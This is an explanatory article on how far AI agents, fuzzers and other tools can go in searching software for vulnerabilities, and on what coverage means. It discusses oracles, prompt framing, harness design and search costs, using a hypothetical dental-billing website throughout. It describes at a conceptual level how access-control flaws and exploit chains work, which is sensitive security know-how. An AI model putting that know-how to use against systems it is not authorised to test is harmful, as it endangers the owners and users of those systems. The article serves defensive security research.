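# Coverage limits of automated AI search for software vulnerabilities

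## Automated vulnerability search and the meanings of coverage

Automated vulnerability search is the use of programs to find security flaws in other programs. Developers have done this for decades, with tools that scan code for dangerous patterns or feed a program random input until it crashes. Since about 2024, large language models have taken over much of the work of reading unfamiliar code and guessing where it might go wrong, which used to need an expert. An *agent* is an AI model that reads code, runs tools and chooses its next action from the results. Agents now produce long lists of real flaws, but a long list may not mean that the search was thorough. *Coverage* is the share of some stated set that a search has examined, and the figure depends heavily on which set is used.

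These searches were very capable by the end of 2026. *SoK*, a 2026 survey by Lbath, Suri and colleagues, with co-authors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), concluded that agents find and confirm vulnerabilities in real software without human help. It also concluded that reports from the best systems hold up about as often as an expert's, even with models that anyone can download. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted to selected partners. Public vulnerability records rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026, but the share due to AI is unclear because few records name the tool behind a finding. Anthropic's partner programme, Project Glasswing, found more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according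 to the Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*. In November a start-up used OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber to find a critical flaw in Java, Volz and Freedman reported in *AI helps find major security bug in Java*. All of these numbers count what the searches found. Lbath and colleagues graded systems on the share of reports that prove correct because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a system misses in real software.

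### A flaw, an exploit and a chain

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break a security rule. NIST's *Vulnerabilities* page officially defines it in similar terms, as a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when someone exploits it.

A dental practice might have a website where patients log in to view their numbered bills. When a browser requests bill 1041, the code confirms that the visitor has logged in, fetches the bill from the database and displays it. No line of code checks whether the bill belongs to the visitor, so any patient can read another patient's bill by requesting its number.

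The missing comparison is the vulnerability. The *exploit* is whatever takes advantage of it, in this case just a request for someone else's bill. The rule that patients may open only their own bills is an *invariant*, which is a rule the software should always obey, whether or not anybody wrote it down.

*Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, an advisory that the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued with American and Australian partners, describes flaws of this kind as common and hard to prevent, because each application has its own rules about who may see what and no standard library function can supply them. One of its examples is a 2019 breach that exposed more than 800 million personal financial files at one US organisation.

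Suppose the dental site has a second flaw, a staff password-reset page that accepts a name and a staff number as proof of identity. This check is weak, but outsiders don't know the manager's staff number, which appears only on the few bills the manager issued. An attacker who can read other people's bills can find the number there, reset the password and take over an account that opens every patient's file. Neither flaw alone gives the attacker that account, but together they form an *exploit chain*, a sequence of steps, often using several flaws, that achieves an attacker's goal. Real attacks rarely rely on one bug, as the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare observed in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its account of testing Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its code repositories.

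### Ways of searching

*Fuzzing* means testing a program with many generated inputs and watching for failures. It scales well, but it needs an *oracle*, a test that decides whether an observed behaviour counts as a flaw. In fuzzing, the oracle is usually a crash detector.

*Static analysis* examines code without running it. The analyser builds a simplified model of the program, such as a graph of how data moves between functions, and looks for dangerous patterns in it. The model over-approximates, meaning it includes behaviour the real program never shows, and this causes false alarms. *Symbolic execution* treats inputs as unknowns and uses a constraint solver to find which values would send the program down each path. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) write in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* that fuzzing scales but may leave paths unexplored, while symbolic execution is precise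 but does not scale.

An agent can use any of these tools, and it can also read the code directly. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a very simple setup. The agent received an isolated container holding a project and its source code, along with a one-paragraph prompt that amounted to a request to find a vulnerability. It read the code, formed a hypothesis about where a flaw might be, ran the program to test it, and used the result to choose what to try next. It finished with either a bug report or a statement that no bug existed. A *run* is one such attempt, from a fresh start until the agent stops or its budget runs out. The *harness* is the program around the model that gives it tools, splits up the work, sets budgets and collects findings.

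The loop has a built-in selection effect. Bajaj and colleagues place two steps before it, in which the agent maps the target's components and then chooses which components and kinds of flaw to examine. Anything the agent leaves out at that point never becomes a hypothesis. *Code-Augur* (2026), a paper on inferring what code ought to do, describes a smaller-scale case in which an agent saw a check on an image's colour format, wrongly concluded that the check also guaranteed the right number of colour channels, and judged the function behind it secure. The agent then ran no test on the function, because agents of this design test only for flaws they already suspect.

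### Five things that coverage can mean

Someone who says that a search "covered" the dental site could mean at least five different things.

The most familiar meaning is **code executed**, which is the share of lines that ran, or of branches, where a branch is one outcome of a decision in the code. Suppose the page that shows bills is tested with three requests. A visitor who has not logged in asks for a bill, a patient called Ana opens her own bill, and Ana asks for a bill number that doesn't exist. Those requests run every line of the page and take every branch, so a coverage tool reports 100%, but the page still has the flaw that lets Ana open another patient's bill. A request for that bill runs the same lines as the request for her own, so adding it to the tests would not change the coverage figure.

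Mature software shows the same gap. The developers of SQLite, a widely used database engine, maintain tests that reach 100% branch coverage. Yet nine of the 21 historical bugs in a recent Anthropic benchmark came from SQLite, as reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). These were logic bugs, where software breaks a rule without necessarily crashing. (The match is loose. The coverage figure describes the current tests, while some of the benchmark's bugs date from as far back as 2016.)

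For an agent that mostly reads, the nearest equivalent is the share of files or lines it has opened, which is also a weak guide. In one security audit described in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.6-terra fully read all four files that held planted defects but missed two of the four defects.

Coverage can also mean **inputs or program states tried**. A state is everything the program holds in memory at a given moment, and one line of code can run in a vast number of states. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues found a flaw in CGIF, an image library, that appears only after a particular sequence of operations fills up a compression table. They note that tests reaching every line and branch could still have missed it. Bajaj and colleagues describe a Linux kernel bug that remained from January 2022 to March 2026 despite continuous fuzzing.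 It occurred only when two threads, one sending data and one changing the configuration, interleaved within a tiny window of time. Typical fuzzers prioritise inputs that reach new code, but no new code ran until the bug was triggered, so the fuzzer had no feedback to guide it towards the bug.

Nobody can put a meaningful percentage on this second sort of coverage for ordinary software. The number of states grows exponentially with the size of the program. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, adds the theoretical limit: no algorithm can decide for arbitrary programs whether some path leads to an exploitable state. (For a particular program and a narrow property, a proof is sometimes possible.)

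A third meaning is **security rules tested**, and this is where the dental site fails. Suppose a fuzzer logs in as Ana and requests every bill number. It has tried every input that matters, including hundreds that break the rule, but it reports nothing because each response is a well-formed page and the crash detector has no information about who owns which bill. To find the flaw, a human or machine tester has to state the rule and check the responses against it.

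CISA warns that not all commercial scanners can detect such flaws, and that those that can may need custom rules. This limitation probably distorts vulnerability statistics as well. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), a ranking from a non-profit that works on web security, puts broken access control first and states that its data largely reflects what the industry can test automatically. Anthropic's benchmark gives some idea of how much it helps a model to know which rule a bug violates. Claude Mythos 5 rediscovered 11 of the 21 bugs from source code alone, and 20 when the researchers also supplied the violated invariant.

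A third meaning of coverage is the share of **known flaws found**, or *recall*. A tester takes a list of documented vulnerabilities and counts how many the search rediscovers. This yields a percentage, which the previous two meanings rarely do, but it doesn't account for flaws missing from the list. The security company Forescout ran an AI-based system on ten networking components, and it rediscovered 33 of 82 known vulnerabilities, about 40%, according to Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026). The same search confirmed 66 previously unreported vulnerabilities, so the list of 82 was far from complete, and a search that scored 100% on it could have missed all 66.

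The last meaning of coverage is **chains explored**, or which combinations of flaws a search has examined. Even a full list of flaws doesn't show which of them combine. Ten flaws allow 90 ordered pairs, 720 ordered triples and 5,040 ordered sequences of four. Most of these are useless to an attacker, but someone has to find the ones that work. Combinations matter because modern systems are built so that a single flaw achieves little. The Linux kernel, for example, places its code and data at random locations in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know what to overwrite until a second flaw reveals the layout. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview joined two, three or four kernel vulnerabilities into a working exploit. Cloudflare found that other models, in the same harness, discovered a fair number of the same bugs but stopped before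 connecting them. The searches were therefore fairly close in the number of flaws found, but not in the number of chains.

### Detection probability and path dependence

The Anthropic results suggest that how hard a bug is to find depends on the model searching for it. On the same 21 bugs, with source code only, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rediscovered one, Claude Opus 4.5 five and Claude Mythos 5.2 fifteen. Some of that increase could come from memory, since the newer models recalled most of the older bugs without seeing any code. But there were nine bugs that none of the models recognised, and on those the number rediscovered still rose from zero to one to five.

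*Detection probability* is the chance that one run, with a given model and set-up, finds a given vulnerability. It can be written p(v; m, h, q, b), where v is the vulnerability, m the model, h the harness, q the prompt and b the budget. Changing any of these can change p. The researchers ran each method three times per bug and counted a success in any of the three, so the benchmark counts do not directly estimate p. How the chance of at least one success grows over repeated runs depends on how similar the runs are.

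A search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, shows how much the set-up affects the meaning of a detection rate. Carlini and colleagues ran their harness on it about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total. Their most critical finding was a 27-year-old flaw that allows a remote attacker to crash the machine, and the run that found it cost less than $50. The harness had pointed each agent at a different file, so the rate of one in a thousand combines the chance that a run starts in the right place with the chance that an agent starting there notices the flaw. The second chance could be quite high.

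A run's starting point also matters because what an agent sees early on affects where it looks next, and therefore what it finds. This is called *path dependence*. An agent that opens the dental site's billing code first may notice the missing check and then look for other pages that lack one. An agent that starts with the password-reset page may use its whole budget on logins. Carlini and colleagues, writing in February 2026 about Claude Opus 4.6, which has since been overtaken, describe a search of the document-processing program GhostScript. The agent tried fuzzing and then manual analysis, both without success. It then read the project's history of changes, came across an old security fix, and found a new vulnerability by looking for other places that called the same function without the fix. The agent's later steps all followed from reading the old fix, though one anecdote can't show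 that it would have failed otherwise.

### One route or all of them

A search that serves an attacker very well can serve a defender badly, because an attacker needs only one route to a goal and a defender wants to find all of them. Suppose a program has ten vulnerabilities, any one of which would be enough for an attacker, and a run finds each with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The run is almost certain to find at least one (probability 1 − 0.2¹⁰), but has only about an 11% chance of finding all ten (0.8¹⁰).

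Attacks that chain several flaws complicate this, partly in the defender's favour. An attacker who needs two particular flaws, with an 80% chance of finding each, has a 64% chance of finding both. The defender can break the chain by fixing either one. Layered defences also help. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found many Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it could not turn any of them into a working remote exploit.

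But fixing a flaw also requires a search, because a proper fix has to account for every code path that reaches the vulnerability, as CSET points out. Developers often block only the attack they have seen and leave the cause in place. On the dental site, a developer might add the ownership check to the page that displays bills and forget that the "print this bill" link fetches the same record through different code.

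## How the test for success and the wording of the task limit what is found

A search for vulnerabilities has two objectives: the oracle, which is the test for what counts as a flaw, and the written task, which describes what an agent should look for and when it should stop. A flaw that the oracle classes as normal behaviour never reaches the list of confirmed findings, however long the search runs. The written task is a looser limit that changes which ideas an agent tries and how readily it calls something a flaw.

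The half-finished repair on the dental site would pass a weak oracle that checks only whether the original request still opens another patient's bill, even though the "print this bill" link stays open. Researchers at Northwestern University found a similar problem in AI-written patches for 112 real security bugs, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026). Many benchmarks grade a patch by checking whether the input that used to crash the program still does. The researchers also ran the tests that each project's maintainers had written for the real fix. Of the patches that stopped the crash, a third of those written by Claude Opus 4.7, which newer Claude models have since overtaken, failed those tests. For a bug in PHP, a patch that rejects unusual-looking input stops the crash but breaks calls that PHP ought to accept. The stricter test also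 made mistakes. It once failed a correct fix because the agent had added a test that clashed with the maintainers' file.

### What each kind of oracle can recognise

A crash detector is the easiest oracle to set up, because it doesn't require any knowledge of what the program is for. It catches memory corruption, some arithmetic errors and attempts to use an empty memory address. Testers usually add sanitizers, extra checks that halt the program when it touches memory it shouldn't, because many such errors wouldn't otherwise cause a crash. But a crash detector misses flaws that leave the program running normally, as on the dental site.

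A differential test runs two things that ought to agree and reports any disagreement. In SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit*, an engineer describes using one on compilers. The engineer generated random programs, put each through part of a compiler, and checked that the result still did the same thing as the original, so the test could catch bugs that didn't crash the compiler. In a few weeks, this found five bugs in one optimisation stage of LLVM, a widely used compiler.

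On the dental site, a tester could send the same request to the bill page and the print link and compare the responses. After the half-finished repair, the page blocks the request but the link still returns the bill, so the test exposes the flaw. Before the repair, both would have returned the bill and the test would have passed, because comparing two pieces of code can't reveal a mistake they share.

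An assertion is a statement, in the code or in a test, of something that must be true at that point. The dental site's developer could assert, just before the page displays a bill, that the bill belongs to the visitor. Property-based testing extends this idea by having the tester state a rule that should hold for every input, while a program generates inputs until one breaks it. Anthropic used an agent to test Python libraries such as NumPy and Pandas this way and found hundreds of potential bugs. It argues that the technique suits many logic bugs with security consequences. But an assertion covers only the rule that somebody thought to write, and only in the place where they put it, so an assertion on the bill page does not cover the print link.

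A permission check compares what the software allowed with a list of who may do what. A tester logs in as two patients, requests each one's records from the other's account by every known route, and checks whether any are returned. This would catch the missing ownership check on both the page and the link. But the list can be wrong. The site's designers chose to let the password-reset page accept a name and a staff number, so a permission check based on their rules would not flag it.

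A comparison between tools can reverse depending on which flaws are counted. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares Fuzzilli, a fuzzer, with BigSleep, an AI bug finder. Google runs both on V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. From April to September 2026, BigSleep filed more reports than Fuzzilli, 441 to 316, but Fuzzilli filed far more reports labelled as vulnerabilities, 178 to 95. After duplicates were removed, BigSleep had slightly more vulnerabilities that led to a fix, 45 to 37.

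Both early counts are misleading. BigSleep reported many configuration faults, which were real but had little effect on security. Some of Fuzzilli's reports were repeats, because the automatic sorting could treat two slightly different crash records as two bugs. The final count is the most sensible of the three, but it depends on which reports developers chose to act on.

### How much lies beyond a crash detector

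Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an AI system called NOVA that read the source code of 3,915 open-source projects over two months. According to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs*, NOVA reported 14,090 vulnerabilities, and its own validation stage confirmed each one. Only 557 of them (4%) were memory or calculation errors. The categories that suit fuzzing, which are these errors plus resource-management and denial-of-service flaws, totaled 1,121 (8%). The other 92% were mostly flaws that leave a program running normally, such as missing permission checks and file requests that reach outside the intended folder.

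The types of vulnerability found varied by language. Findings in C and C++, where programmers manage memory by hand, were concentrated in memory safety. Broken access control was the most common type in PHP, Java and Python. Network World's *Palo Alto Networks at Black Hat* reports that authorisation and access-control flaws made up as much as 60% of the Python findings.

Fuzzers had already tested a lot of open-source code, so the 8% is not the share of all vulnerabilities that fuzzing can find. Google's OSS-Fuzz service launched in 2016 and by August 2023 had helped developers find and fix more than 10,000 flaws in 1,000 projects. Those flaws were gone from any of this code that NOVA examined. The choice of projects also matters, because a few large applications heavily influence every percentage. Four of Unit 42's six project groups together held fewer than a hundred projects but produced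 over half the findings.

A count of findings can also exceed the number of separate flaws. NOVA produced 5,421 findings about software supply chains, but only 1,280 were flaws in shared packages. The other 4,141 were applications whose code reaches one of the flawed packages, which is useful for each application's owner to know.

Outsiders can't yet check much of this, because Unit 42 has not named the affected projects or published official vulnerability identifiers. Only 85 of the findings matched public records. Most of those records appeared two to eight weeks after NOVA had found the flaw, which is decent evidence for those 85 findings but little evidence for the other 14,005. The general pattern is still believable, since one would expect it from a system that reads code for meaning, whereas earlier tools mostly watched for crashes.

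### Forming the hypothesis

Without a crash to watch for, an agent has to work out which rule the code might break. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested how well models do this. It compared four methods, and the results already given for its benchmark of 21 historical bugs come from one of them.

Help Net Security reports that, besides the nine SQLite bugs, the set-up included eight from image-png, which handles image files, and four from the compression tools zstd and Brotli. The model received the unpatched source code but not the patch, and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. After the run, the researchers scored the inputs with a differential test, counting an input as a rediscovery if the patched and unpatched versions responded to it differently.

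In agentic code review, the model reads the code and looks for flaws. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) explains that in an informal correctness proof, the model tries to prove the program correct, and every failure of the proof points to a bug. The other two methods paired the model with a fuzzer or a symbolic execution engine.

| Method (Claude Mythos 5) | Bugs found, invariant withheld | Bugs found, invariant supplied |
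|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the engine |
| Fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

To rediscover a bug, the model has to suspect the right rule and then find an input that breaks it. When given the rule, the two better methods almost always found such an input. If that step was equally easy in the blind trials, the model suspected the right rule for roughly 11 in 20 bugs under code review and 8 in 21 under proofs. Anthropic's researchers also single out "forming the hypothesis given only the source code" as a continuing challenge. On this evidence, better tools for confirming a suspicion would have added little for these two methods.

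However, the supplied rule was also a strong hint. Of all the rules SQLite should follow, the researchers supplied the one that the code broke, which narrows down where to look. A model might be able to state that rule along with five hundred others and still fail a blind trial because it spent its effort on the wrong ones. Supplying fifty true rules, only one of which the code broke, would help to separate a failure to infer rules from a failure to choose among them. Both are failures to form the hypothesis, but they call for different remedies.

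An agent that missed its target in a blind run may still have found another real bug, for which the grader gave no credit. Across the benchmark runs, agents found 316 distinct bugs outside the list of 21. Maintainers already knew about or had fixed 189 of these, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127. Because the grader needed a patch to compare against, the researchers used an AI judge to verify the extra bugs, and its verdicts are probably less certain than a measured difference in output.

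Outside the benchmark, informal proofs did especially well on software with a clear, public rule. In the programming language Rust, the rule is that code written in the "safe" style never touches invalid memory. Faisal reports that when Anthropic asked Claude to prove this, the model produced several dozen counterexamples, including a five-line program that revealed a compiler bug dating from 2019. Anthropic describes these as bugs, not vulnerabilities in the traditional sense. The same method found more than 100 bugs in the Linux component that checks whether small programs can safely run inside the kernel. In both cases the rule was available from the start, much as it was in the informed trials. Few business applications have such precise rules. For example, probably nobody has written down that a dental patient may open only their own bills.

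### Turning guessed rules into targets

A model's guess about a rule can also become an oracle for another tool. In Code-Augur, a system from the National University of Singapore, an agent that judges a piece of code to be secure must state the conditions its judgement depends on. The system writes these conditions into the source code as assertions, and a fuzzer tries to make them fail. If one fails, either the code has a flaw or the assertion was wrong. In the second case, the agent refines the assertion and the fuzzer tries again.

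The colour-format mistake described earlier came from a library called Little CMS. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, an essay about Code-Augur, explains why ordinary fuzzing also has trouble finding it. The library's check has a special case that accepts a wildcard format without comparing the number of colour channels. The mismatched numbers then sit in memory as ordinary integers and do no visible harm until much later, when a different function uses them and reads past the end of a buffer. As with the Linux kernel bug described earlier, a normal fuzzer gets no feedback to guide it towards the mistake.

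An assertion that the two channel counts must match makes the mismatch itself a failure. Code-Augur also credits the fuzzer for inputs that come closer to breaking an assertion, even if they run no new code. For example, if one number must stay below another, an input that narrows the gap counts as progress.

An assertion can still find problems after the bug that prompted it has been fixed. In GPSD, software for reading satellite-navigation receivers, Code-Augur inferred that the number of visible satellites must stay below the size of the array that stores them. Maintainers fixed an overflow by limiting a loop in one function, and the sanitizers stopped reporting errors. But the assertion kept failing because about ten other parts of the program still copied unchecked values into the same variable.

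Code-Augur found between 34% and 370% more bugs than other agent-based systems on two benchmarks. It also found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 16 of which developers have fixed or confirmed. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, fuzzing found one bug of 21 even when the rule was supplied. The most likely explanation is that the rules were of different kinds. Code-Augur's assertions are mostly shallow and local, such as limits on a number or the size of an array, and a fuzzer can measure how close it is to breaking them. Many logic rules don't allow this. A decoded image, for example, is either right or wrong, and it may not be meaningful to call one nearly wrong.

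Assertions that an agent guesses reflect its misunderstandings of the program. If it wrongly infers that any logged-in patient may open any bill, it will write an assertion that allows this, and fuzzing will not expose the flaw. The agent also writes no assertions for parts of the program it leaves out at the start.

### Wording and the willingness to report

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured how the written task and other text around the code affect a model's verdict when the code stays the same. It tested GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and five open models, all of which newer models have since surpassed. Each model judged a piece of code safe or vulnerable and explained why in at most ten words. The C and C++ test set held 435 vulnerable samples and 435 benign counterparts. The Java and Python sets held only vulnerable code.

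The researchers varied three kinds of context. *Framing* was how the prompt described the job, for example as verifying that code follows security guidelines or as identifying violations of them. *Anchoring* meant telling the model the result of an earlier automated check. The *halo effect* came from a description of the code's author, such as a senior security engineer or a new junior developer. Each kind of context had a reassuring and an alarming version, and the researchers also ran a neutral prompt.

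Their measure, susceptibility, is the gap in recall between the two versions, relative to recall under the neutral prompt:

susceptibility = |recall with alarming context − recall with reassuring context| ÷ recall with neutral prompt

Suppose a model flags 60% of the vulnerable samples under the neutral prompt, 70% under the alarming one and 50% under the reassuring one. Its susceptibility is the 20-point gap between the last two divided by the neutral 60%, or about 33%. Averaged over all the models, languages and wordings, susceptibility was 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for an earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author's reputation. These figures compare prompts that push in opposite directions, so 33.2% doesn't mean that one prompt made the models miss a third of the flaws. The same gap in percentage points also produces a higher susceptibility for a model with lower neutral recall.

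All eight models reported more vulnerabilities under the alarming framing. The other two contexts, an earlier verdict and the author's reputation, had less consistent effects. GPT 5.2 flagged less code when the prompt said that a previous analysis had found it vulnerable. The author's reputation had almost no average effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only because many changed verdicts cancelled out. With one pair of author descriptions, the model flagged 12 vulnerable samples only when the author was described as junior and 15 only when the author was described as senior.

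With the alarming prompts, models found more flaws but also raised more false alarms. Asking for violations of coding guidelines, for example, raised recall on C and C++ by about 16 percentage points over the neutral prompt, but false alarms rose by more than recall in seven of the eight models. Across all the C and C++ comparisons, each percentage point of difference in recall came with 0.994 of a point of difference in the false positive rate, the share of benign samples that a model flags. Shahriar and colleagues compare the effect to a volume knob. The context made a model more or less willing to answer "vulnerable" without making it better at telling vulnerable code from benign code.

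The explanations support this reading. GPT 5.2 called nine vulnerable samples safe under two other prompts, but vulnerable when the prompt named a senior author. It identified the actual flaw in two of them, was partly right in two more, and described a problem that didn't exist in the other five. All nine counted as successes in the recall figure because the test checked only the verdict, not the explanation.

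The rates of real finds and false alarms were almost bound to move together, however, because the models could barely tell vulnerable samples from safe ones. Precision, the share of flagged samples that really are vulnerable, stayed close to 0.5 throughout, which is what random guessing would score on a set that is half vulnerable. Models this weak will flag both groups at similar rates under any prompt. A stronger detector might gain more real finds than false alarms from the same change of wording. But false alarms have been a concern with stronger models too. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* refers to independent tests of models similar to Mythos, in which AI that caught nearly every real bug also reported plausible flaws in code that was already patched and correct.

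Unlike the models in this experiment, an agent that can run the program can test a suspicion and drop it if nothing happens, so a prompt that encourages more suspicions mainly adds computing time. This works only for flaws that the oracle can confirm. For a missing permission check with no written rule behind it, the agent can only give an opinion, and the prompt's wording may matter about as much as it did in the experiment. The study found a related pattern in which the author's reputation had a larger average effect for flaws that required reasoning about the program's state (17 percentage points) than for flaws with a recognisable surface pattern (9 points).

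### When wording adds information

Some changes of wording do more than make a model more willing to report problems. In Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, five models wrote code for ten common situations that cause failures in live systems, then reviewed their own work. A general review caught the critical problem 13 times in 100. When the prompt asked what could break in production, the models caught it every time. The source is a personal blog and covers outages rather than vulnerabilities, and the catch rate alone doesn't show how often the same question would produce warnings about sound code.

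The post still offers a useful example, in which code retried failed requests after fixed delays, so thousands of clients could retry at the same moment and overwhelm a recovering server. The models explained this correctly when asked what would happen if 1,000 clients arrived at once. That question nearly states the answer. It guides the models as the supplied invariant did in Anthropic's experiment, and someone had to know enough to ask it.

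The choice of task also affects public statistics about AI-found flaws. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that half of the vulnerabilities Google's threat intelligence group identified as likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. The group rated 39% of the likely AI finds as low risk, against 69% of the rest. Google's researchers think the difference largely reflects the assignments, rather than a natural advantage of AI at finding serious flaws, because research programmes point their agents at infrastructure and sensitive privilege boundaries. The comparison also misses an unknown number of AI finds, since few records list the tool used.

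### Stopping at the first successful attack

A task can also limit a search by defining when it ends. *APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for automated penetration testing, which means attacking a computer, with permission, to test its defences. The system's goal is to get in and copy out a sensitive file. At the start of each cycle, it checks whether it has done this, and stops if it has. On a deliberately vulnerable practice machine, it succeeded in 84.29% of attempts against seven vulnerable services, compared with 48.57% and 18.57% for two earlier systems.

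Those are good results for an attacker, but they measure only whether a run gets in. A run that reaches the file through the first service it attacks ends without testing the other six. If every run succeeded through one of the seven services, chosen with equal probability, it would take about 18 runs on average to get in through each service at least once.¹ In practice, the runs would probably favour the easiest service, and it could take far more of them to get in through the hardest.

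Finding one bug doesn't complete BigSleep's task, by contrast. Groß explains that Google prompts it to review new changes to V8's code once a day and to write a test case for any bugs it discovers. An agent with such a task may still stop after a few finds, but the instruction allows it to continue. Each bug it lists needs a separate check. APT-Agent's objective is much easier to verify, since this only requires checking whether the system has the file.

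¹ The average is 7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/7), or about 18.2.

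## How effort is divided across a codebase and when a search stops

Even with a good oracle and a well-worded task, an agent can only find flaws in code it examines. Cloudflare found that one agent working through a repository covers less than 0.1% of it before *compaction*, when the conversation grows too long for the model and the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary. In 7.5 million lines of code, roughly the size of the FreeBSD operating system's kernel, that would be fewer than 7,500 lines. Large searches therefore split the code among many agents, and the split affects which flaws they can find.

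### Anthropic's method, step by step

Carlini and colleagues published the procedure they used with Mythos Preview. The model first scores every file in the project from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that handles logins or interprets raw data from the internet might get a 5. The harness starts agents on the highest-scoring files and works down the list.

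Ranking saves money, since many files contain nothing an attacker could use. But the model guesses the scores before any agent has tested the code, and if the budget runs out partway, no agent starts on the files at the bottom. On the dental site, the login and bill pages would probably score high, but the code behind the "print this bill" link might look like a formatting routine and get a 2. Searching a random sample of low-scoring files would give some idea of how much the ranking misses.

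Each agent focuses on a different file, because otherwise hundreds of agents might all report the same conspicuous bug. Each agent still has access to the whole project and can follow a call into another file, but no agent is specifically assigned to find flaws that depend on several files.

The OpenBSD flaw suited this arrangement because all its parts sit in one function, so an agent assigned to that file had all the code it needed. The function tracks the data a remote machine has received. It checks the end of each reported range but not the start, which is usually harmless. Later, it can write through a null pointer, but only if a single number is both low and high. A start value far outside the normal range meets this contradictory condition by making the arithmetic overflow.

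Finally, a fresh agent receives each bug report and must confirm that the bug is "real and interesting". This spares human reviewers from reports of faults that affect one user in a million. The check can also discard bugs that would be useful in an exploit chain. For example, the weakness in the dental site's password-reset page looks minor to anyone who doesn't know that the bill page leaks staff numbers. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks saw Mythos Preview combine low-severity bugs into serious exploits. A filter that judges reports one at a time probably misses some of these combinations.

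### What the OpenBSD search cost

The thousand-run search of OpenBSD described earlier used this method. It produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. Carlini and colleagues warn that the price of the successful run, under $50, "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Finding the flaw meant paying for the unsuccessful runs too. If its file had been equally likely to come up anywhere in the order, a team that stopped after 500 runs would have had a 50% chance of missing it. A good ranking improves those odds, but the amount depends on the file's place in the queue, which wasn't published. The total of just under $20,000 also paid for the other findings. If "several dozen" means about 40, that is roughly $500 per finding. A similar search of FFmpeg, a widely used video library, took several hundred runs and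 cost about $10,000.

### Starting from past bugs

A harness can also organise the work around mistakes developers have made before. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) describes AFuzz, which gives an agent the report of an old bug, called a seed. The agent works out the underlying mistake, looks for other places where it might occur, and tests each suspicion by running code.

One seed was a flaw that BigSleep had found in Chrome's V8 engine. A V8 compiler stored a count in 16 bits, which can't hold a number above 65,535. AFuzz found the same mistake in another V8 compiler. The surrounding code and triggering input were entirely different there, so a tool that matches code patterns would have had little to match.

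Using the older Claude Opus 4.6, AFuzz found 40 bugs in V8, three of which were duplicates of known reports. Park and Yun also ran the system without seeds to see how much they helped, spending about $1,000 at each of three effort levels. It found three, two and four bugs with seeds, and one, one and none without them. These counts are small, but the agents also repeated themselves more without seeds. Between 19% and 27% of their ideas overlapped with earlier ones, compared with 1% to 8% with seeds.

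To detect repeats, AFuzz records each location an agent has investigated and the flaw the agent suspected there. If a later agent proposes a similar idea within about 20 lines of the same place, the system rejects the idea. This saves money, but it also steers later agents away from real flaws that an earlier agent wrongly dismissed.

The budget covered only about 750 of the 3,146 seeds, so their order mattered. AFuzz picks each new seed to be as different as possible from those already used. In a trial of 100 seeds, 94% of the agents' ideas were new with this order, compared with 80% when the newest bugs came first. But a random order led to six bugs, the diverse order to three and the newest-first order to two. These counts are too small to show which order is best.

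Seeds also steer the search towards flaws that resemble recorded ones. A new kind of mistake has no seed, and many projects have no detailed public bug history. But seeds can sometimes come from similar software. AFuzz used V8's bug history to find 19 bugs, one of them a duplicate, in two other browser engines.

### Starting from dangerous operations

Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes Gondar, a system for Java programs. Gondar starts from *sinks*, which are operations that could do damage if an attacker controlled them, such as running a system command or querying a database. Static analysis lists every sink in the program, usually thousands. Further analysis and an AI agent then remove sinks that appear unexploitable, leaving a few hundred that include more than 96% of the exploitable ones. Other agents study the paths to each remaining sink and write inputs to reach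 and exploit it, while a fuzzer varies those inputs.

Gondar exploited 41 of 54 test vulnerabilities in 22 projects using Gemini 2.5 Pro, which other models have since surpassed. The fuzzer alone exploited eight. Seven vulnerabilities were exploited only when the agents and the fuzzer worked together, because the agents could build an input with the right structure and the fuzzer could then adjust the details.

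The filter misses up to 4% of exploitable sinks, but starting the search from sinks may miss more vulnerabilities. On the dental site, such a search would examine the bill page because it queries a database. The agent would check whether a visitor could inject a command into the query, correctly conclude that this was impossible, and move on. It would overlook the missing ownership check because that flaw doesn't involve misusing the query.

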